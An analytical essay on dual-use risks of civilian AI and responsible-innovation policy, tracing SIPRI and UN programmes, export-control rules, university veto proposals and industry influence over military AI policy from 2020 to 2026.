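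Simmons-Edler and colleagues nevertheless want clear boundaries inside universities. They propose that universities disclose their military funding and keep civilian and military staff, models and computers apart. Students and junior researchers would join classified projects only by explicit choice. This combination seems more workable than either a total ban or unrestricted cooperation, although researchers who advise a ministry on safety may still help it field better weapons. Lushenko, a coauthor, works at the US Army War College, so the proposal comes partly from inside the military.

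### Ethics without enforcement

Most of these proposals depend on people being willing to lose money or prestige. Klimburg-Witjes and Huettenrauch (2021) note in *Contextualizing Security Innovation*, a study of border technology, that critics have called RRI an industry-driven attempt to win public legitimacy. In the life sciences, US policy documents adopted the biosecurity board's recommendations, but according to Grinbaum and Adomaitis these had no lasting effect on science. Biologists were asked to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible" across fourteen categories of damage, which was hard to turn into laboratory practice.

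Enforcement could be even harder in AI, because the American rules on risky biology work mainly through government grants, whereas private companies pay for most large language models. Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept that their own framework would lack "teeth" for this reason. They still see political value in it, because it would oblige governments and scientists to discuss the risks openly.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, which does not cite the SIPRI report, want institutions to have a binding veto. A committee could stop the transfer or deployment of research if it found a credible risk of military integration, abusive surveillance or a breach of international law. Researchers would have a right of appeal and protection from retaliation, and people from the communities most exposed to the technology would share the power to decide.

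They support the proposal with a small mathematical model. In a chain of *n* organisations, the enforceable share of responsibility is α^(*n*−1)/*n*, where α is the chance that each additional organisation coordinates with the rest. This is about 13% with their default values, α = 0.95 and *n* = 6. A second formula represents competition for funding, in which an organisation gains more by abandoning restraint when its rivals are restrained. With the default values, restraint settles at 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model multiplies these two figures by the amount of ethics documentation, so even complete documentation would prevent only about 2% of the harm.

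These numbers come from values the authors chose, so they illustrate the argument but aren't evidence for it. The benefit of a veto is also an assumption, since the model sets enforceable responsibility at 100% once a veto exists and restraint at whatever level the veto imposes. A real committee might give in to a university president, or block a project that a rival then completes. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge the risk of capture by hostile interests. They also say the veto should apply to transfer and deployment but not to publication. That distinction is hard to maintain in AI, because publishing a model can amount to transferring it.

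Export controls, on which the 2020 report builds, carry legal penalties but cover only some transfers. A university veto would apply only within that university. Krauel and Frewer (2024), in *Dual use concerns in artificial intelligence and the neurosciences*, suggest that governments consider a new intergovernmental agency to monitor research. Such an agency could monitor laboratories that no university committee can, but states would first have to agree to create it.

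## How SIPRI and the United Nations applied and revised the idea, 2022 to 2026

### From a proposal to a teaching programme

On 18 November 2022, the Council of the European Union agreed to fund a joint programme of SIPRI and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The two organisations ran the programme, called Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security, from early 2023. According to SIPRI's *Responsible innovation in AI for peace and security*, a short description of the programme, people who work on civilian AI often do not know that its misuse could endanger peace, or what they could do about it. The programme was meant to teach them this, especially "the next generation of AI practitioners". Much of it was for graduate students, whereas the 2020 recommendations were for institutions and governments.

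UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025) records the early workshops. Malmö had 24 participants from 17 countries in November 2023, Tallinn had 18 from 13 countries in February 2024, and Lisbon had 18 from 11 countries in June 2024. Further workshops followed in Brussels and New York. Over two days, the students attended seminars and worked through fictional scenarios in which a red team looked for ways to misuse a system and a blue team looked for ways to prevent the misuse. Students from China attended all three early workshops.

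Sixty students is a tiny number for a field this size, and attendance figures don't measure whether any of them later changed a project. The organisers seem to have understood the problem of scale, because they also held roundtables with professors and put teaching material online, which a professor can use with a new class every year.

Members of the programme also argued their case in public. At a UN side event in October 2024, Kerstin Vignard, who had co-written UNIDIR's 2020 study of arms control, disputed the idea that innovation is inherently fragile or beneficial and said that many researchers do not know that policymakers want their help. In June 2025 Boulanin and Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist on the programme's advisory board, wrote a guest article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, *Navigating the dual-use dilemma*. They asked how researchers can keep the benefits of open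 access while avoiding unintended consequences.

The 2022 drug-discovery study that produced the toxic molecules Trusilo and Danks mention is often cited in this debate. It demonstrated a risk at the design stage but did not show how much the later stages would hinder an attacker. Boulanin and colleagues also use it as an example of careful publication, because the researchers described the general logic of the experiment but left out the full details.

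In July 2025 UNODA and SIPRI launched their *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security*, by Boulanin, Charles Ovink of UNODA and Jules Palayer of SIPRI. The handbook is for teachers who want to add the subject to a technical course and for people reading it on their own. In its classroom activities, students discuss how others could misuse their research and what technical steps they could take to prevent it.

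The handbook describes responsible AI as safe, secure, legal, ethical, trustworthy, and socially desirable and sustainable. "Safe" means that a system performs as intended and that its designers have limited the damage if it fails. "Secure" means that it is protected against both attack and misuse. Including misuse partly corrects the neglect of war in earlier AI principles, because a reliable tracker that anyone can attach to a bomb would count as safe but not secure.

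### The November 2025 report

The programme's main research product is the 2025 report by Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink on the risks of civilian AI. They drew on desk research and on seven thematic dialogues, two public panels, six closed-door roundtables with companies, five student workshops and four roundtables with professors. More than 200 experts contributed.

The researchers sort the risks by how the harm happens. Misuse means deliberately using a technology in a harmful way its makers did not intend. Their examples include criminals who used Anthropic's model Claude in 2025 to choose which data to steal, set ransom amounts and write threatening notes. Their example of physical misuse is the use of DJI's drones in Ukraine.

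**Accidental risks** can arise without a malicious user. Chatbots that get facts wrong can spread so many errors online that people stop trusting official information. If a large cyberattack then paralysed part of a country, its government might struggle to calm public demands for retaliation against whichever state people blamed. The researchers also count loss of human control over very capable AI as an accidental risk, one they describe as highly contested among the experts.

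**Structural risks** come from how AI as a whole changes societies. Automation could cause unemployment and unrest, or give a few states a decisive military advantage. People who depend on AI for difficult thinking might lose the skills to judge its advice. Mining cobalt and lithium for AI hardware can damage land and health in poorer countries and contribute to local conflicts.

The researchers asked a small group of experts to rate their concern about misuse from 0 to 5 and to judge whether generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, had introduced new threats or mainly changed existing ones. The averages below are calculated from the published answers.

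| Kind of misuse | Average concern | Experts who gave a 5 | Experts who saw new threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political, such as surveillance and deception | 4.9 | 14 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Cyberattacks | 4.4 | 9 of 15 | 9 of 14 |
| Physical attacks | 3.7 | 1 of 14 | 3 of 11 |

At most 15 of the project's 200 participants answered each question. The gap between political and physical misuse is wide enough to suggest a real difference in this group's level of concern, but the order of the top two is less certain. When the researchers asked which kind of misuse should be the international community's primary concern, political misuse received 10 of 21 answers, cyberattacks 6 and physical attacks 5. The invited experts cannot represent the whole AI community, and their level of concern does not measure how likely an attack is.

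Consultations are better at uncovering obstacles that nobody has thought to count than at providing evidence of success. A student can explain why colleagues avoid the ethics board, and a small company can explain which form it would actually fill in. Several large companies told the researchers that they had detected or quickly stopped many forms of misuse, but a company cannot report misuse it did not notice.

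### What companies and universities do in practice

Boulanin and colleagues describe two methods that the largest AI companies use to test models before release. In benchmarking, specialists write questions and answers on a dangerous subject and score the model's replies. The companies can automate this, but the score depends on the quality of the questions, and a model may do well only because the answers were in its training data. In red-teaming, people or other AI systems probe the model interactively for harmful abilities and weak safeguards.

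Red teams also miss some kinds of misuse. Before releasing two of its early language models, OpenAI concentrated on malware and misleading political content, and was surprised when people used the models to advertise a dubious medical product and act out racist fantasies. RRI depends on foreseeing misuse, so these gaps limit the method and are a reason to monitor use after release.

Companies can then filter what a model produces, restrict who may use it, or cut off customers who break the rules. Boston Dynamics, which makes robot dogs, developed ways to detect when someone has attached a weapon to one or fired that weapon. DJI's public statement against military use seems weak by comparison, although skilled users can remove technical barriers.

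The big companies have also been inconsistent. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google and Anthropic reportedly rushed to release their own products, and many safety staff later left OpenAI over concerns about how careful it was. In early 2025 Meta and YouTube announced looser restrictions. The companies publish little technical detail about their tests, and several told the researchers that publishing more could help attackers get round the safeguards. That worry is reasonable, but without more detail outsiders cannot judge how careful the tests are.

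Small and medium-sized companies said dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. They make up the largest share of Europe's AI industry, and most have nobody whose job is to think about misuse. They asked for checklists, self-assessments and simple ways to screen customers.

At universities, the difficulty of foreseeing harmful uses depends on the kind of work. Doctoral students doing theoretical research said it took a lot of imagination to see one. The danger is easier to see in applied work, such as an algorithm that controls a swarm of drones, because putting the code online makes it available to armies and armed groups too. Large universities often have a review board that could advise, but researchers usually have to approach it themselves. Junior researchers often do not, sometimes even when they have a duty to. Their promotion depends on publications, and they get no credit for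 being cautious.

Boulanin and colleagues name four universities that have tried to bring ethics and responsible innovation into technical teaching: New York University, Delft, Umeå and Tallinn University of Technology. Three of the four had helped host the programme's events. The list may therefore reflect the researchers' contacts more than the quality of the teaching, and the researchers accept that they could not survey universities worldwide.

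### What changed between 2020 and 2025

The most obvious change is that SIPRI moved its starting point from military AI to civilian AI. In 2020 it asked how civilians could help make military AI less dangerous. Its 2025 work included harms from civilian AI that involve no army, such as a faked recording before an election. SIPRI attributes the change partly to the arrival of generative AI and partly to the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, which affected how parts of the industry saw military uses of their work.

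This brings "dual-use" closer to the broad meaning that research ethicists prefer. It also replaces the 2020 division between humanitarian and strategic risks. The newer scheme better explains how harm starts, but it focuses less on what arms control is meant to prevent. Some of the 2025 material, such as the effect of AI on jobs, is only distantly related to that aim.

Responsible innovation is also less suited to this wider range of risks. Boulanin and colleagues write that it could prevent or mitigate "most, if not all" of the risks. This is plausible for misuse, since a laboratory can withhold code or screen its users. But a project review will not stop a state from gaining power through AI, and a small software company has little control over how cobalt is mined.

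Export-control compliance, one of the two foundations of the 2020 proposal, is almost absent from the 2025 recommendations. None of those for companies or universities concerns it, even though small companies asked for customer screening, a basic part of any internal compliance programme. The newer recommendations focus on teaching, peer review, openness about testing and access for independent evaluators. They also include a separate call for international organisations to coordinate work that the UN now divides among several bodies.

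Boulanin and colleagues also became more doubtful about voluntary action. Five years after proposing to build on what researchers and companies were already doing, they concluded that self-governance within the AI community "will not be sufficient".

### Why self-governance falls short

Their reason is that AI safety is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all developers took care, but each can gain by taking less care than the others. The following example uses invented numbers.

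Companies A and B are about to release similar models in a market worth €100 million. A proper misuse review costs €10 million and delays the release. If both companies review, or both skip the review, they share the market equally. If only one skips it, that company gets there first and takes €70 million. Each unreviewed model also causes a scandal that costs both companies €15 million in lost customers. Their profits, in millions of euros, would be:

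| | B reviews | B skips the review |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviews** | A 40, B 40 | A 5, B 55 |
| **A skips the review** | A 55, B 5 | A 20, B 20 |

Whatever B does, A earns €15 million more by skipping the review, and the same is true for B. So both skip it and earn €20 million each instead of €40 million. The public is worse off too, but the table does not include its losses.

A €20 million fine for skipping the review would change both companies' choice, but only if it applies to both. If B is in a country without the fine, B will still skip the review, and A will review its model and earn 5 while B earns 55. This is why Boulanin and colleagues want governments to coordinate minimum standards internationally, and why large companies complain that strict national rules help competitors elsewhere.

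The outcome in this example depends on how much speed is worth. If the faster company took only €54 million of the market, both companies would choose the review even without a fine. Real companies do not know these figures in advance, but the rush after ChatGPT suggests that they believed being early was worth a great deal.

The 2025 recommendations do not quite match this diagnosis. Boulanin and colleagues ask states to support education, independent testing and advice for small companies, and say that much of this can begin without a new international agreement. Such help would let a small company do a review it could not otherwise manage, but it would not remove the reward for being first. Even if the government paid the whole cost of the review, each company in the example would still earn €5 million more by skipping it.

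Governments have been reluctant to go further. Companies lobbied against being legally required, under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, to test whether their models could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. According to Boulanin and colleagues, member states settled on a voluntary code of practice. In the United States, the administration that took office in 2025 revoked an order that had encouraged companies to work with the government on preventing misuse.

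### Export controls in 2026

Kolja Brockmann, who wrote the 2020 report with two others, returned to export controls in a 2026 paper for SIPRI. The paper examines when the controls apply to the parts of an AI system, which depends largely on two phrases in the rules. Software may need a licence if it was "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item, such as a listed weapon. Technical information may need one if it is "required" for that item to reach its controlled performance.

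Basic learning algorithms will usually fail this second test because they have so many uses. Training data is harder to classify. A collection of street photographs could serve almost any purpose, but once someone has labelled every armoured vehicle in it by type, its purpose is much clearer. Brockmann suggests looking for such signs of intention at each stage of development. A finished model can show even more of them because it has been trained for particular tasks. Many arms producers also prepare or commission their own data, which leaves less doubt about what it is for.

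The approach works poorly for general products that militaries can also use, and Brockmann accepts that controlling all of them would seriously disrupt research and trade. Software and information already in the public domain are generally exempt. The catch-all rule for unlisted items does not solve this problem, because it covers only weapons of mass destruction and military use in embargoed countries.

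Enforcement is difficult even when the rule is clear. Investigators may need digital forensics to prove that someone sent a model abroad illegally, and some researchers do not realise they are exporters. Brockmann proposes that states publish how they interpret the two phrases, name the end uses that should trigger controls, and consider listing sensitive technologies such as facial recognition. These changes would make the 2020 idea of working through compliance offices more useful.

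### Voluntary standards and the influence of industry

Responsible AI initiatives, the other foundation of the 2020 proposal, have moved closer to military matters. In February 2026, at an international summit on military AI in Spain, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a project to write guidelines for industry (UNIDIR, 2026). UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* is to cover choices from system design and data to testing and support after delivery. In *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, Khotcholava (2026) argues for the framework on grounds close to SIPRI's in 2020, namely that companies make the important design choices long before anyone deploys a system.

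The guidelines are for companies that already work on military AI. They may help a supplier of targeting software, but a group that builds cattle trackers would have no reason to read them. They are also voluntary, so a company that follows them could still lose business to one that does not.

In a February 2026 report for SIPRI, Netta Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states build their commitments on responsible AI into procurement and publish what they expect of suppliers. If an army refuses to buy a system without proper testing, a supplier that skips the tests loses the sale. This could give companies a commercial reason to take care, but only when they sell to armed forces and the buyer enforces its own terms.

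Companies' promises look less dependable than they did in 2020. Boulanin and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Meta were no longer reluctant to take military contracts. Privacy International and the peace organisation PAX go further in their joint report, *When algorithms go to war*, concluding that companies have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines. Both groups campaign on these issues, and Brockmann's export-control paper was SIPRI's contribution to a project that Privacy International leads.

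By November 2026, SIPRI researchers were warning about a risk in the industry engagement that the institute had long encouraged. In *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun describe how companies' advice can turn into undue influence over policies and standards. Governments want that advice because companies build and maintain much of the technology, but they also insist that decisions belong to states alone. Blanchard and Bruun reply that formal control does not guarantee independent judgement, and that officials need enough knowledge to set the terms of companies' involvement. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues see a similar danger beyond military policy and regard AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

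The warning matters for the talks states are due to hold in Geneva in 2027 and 2028 on what they want from military AI policy, and it also applies to how SIPRI and UNIDIR work. SIPRI held a closed dialogue between states and industry in September 2026 (SIPRI 2026), and some contributors to UNIDIR's guidelines chose to remain anonymous. Privacy can make companies more candid about their failures, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing which company asked for which rule. The organisers could publish the proposals and who made them while keeping the discussion of failures private.
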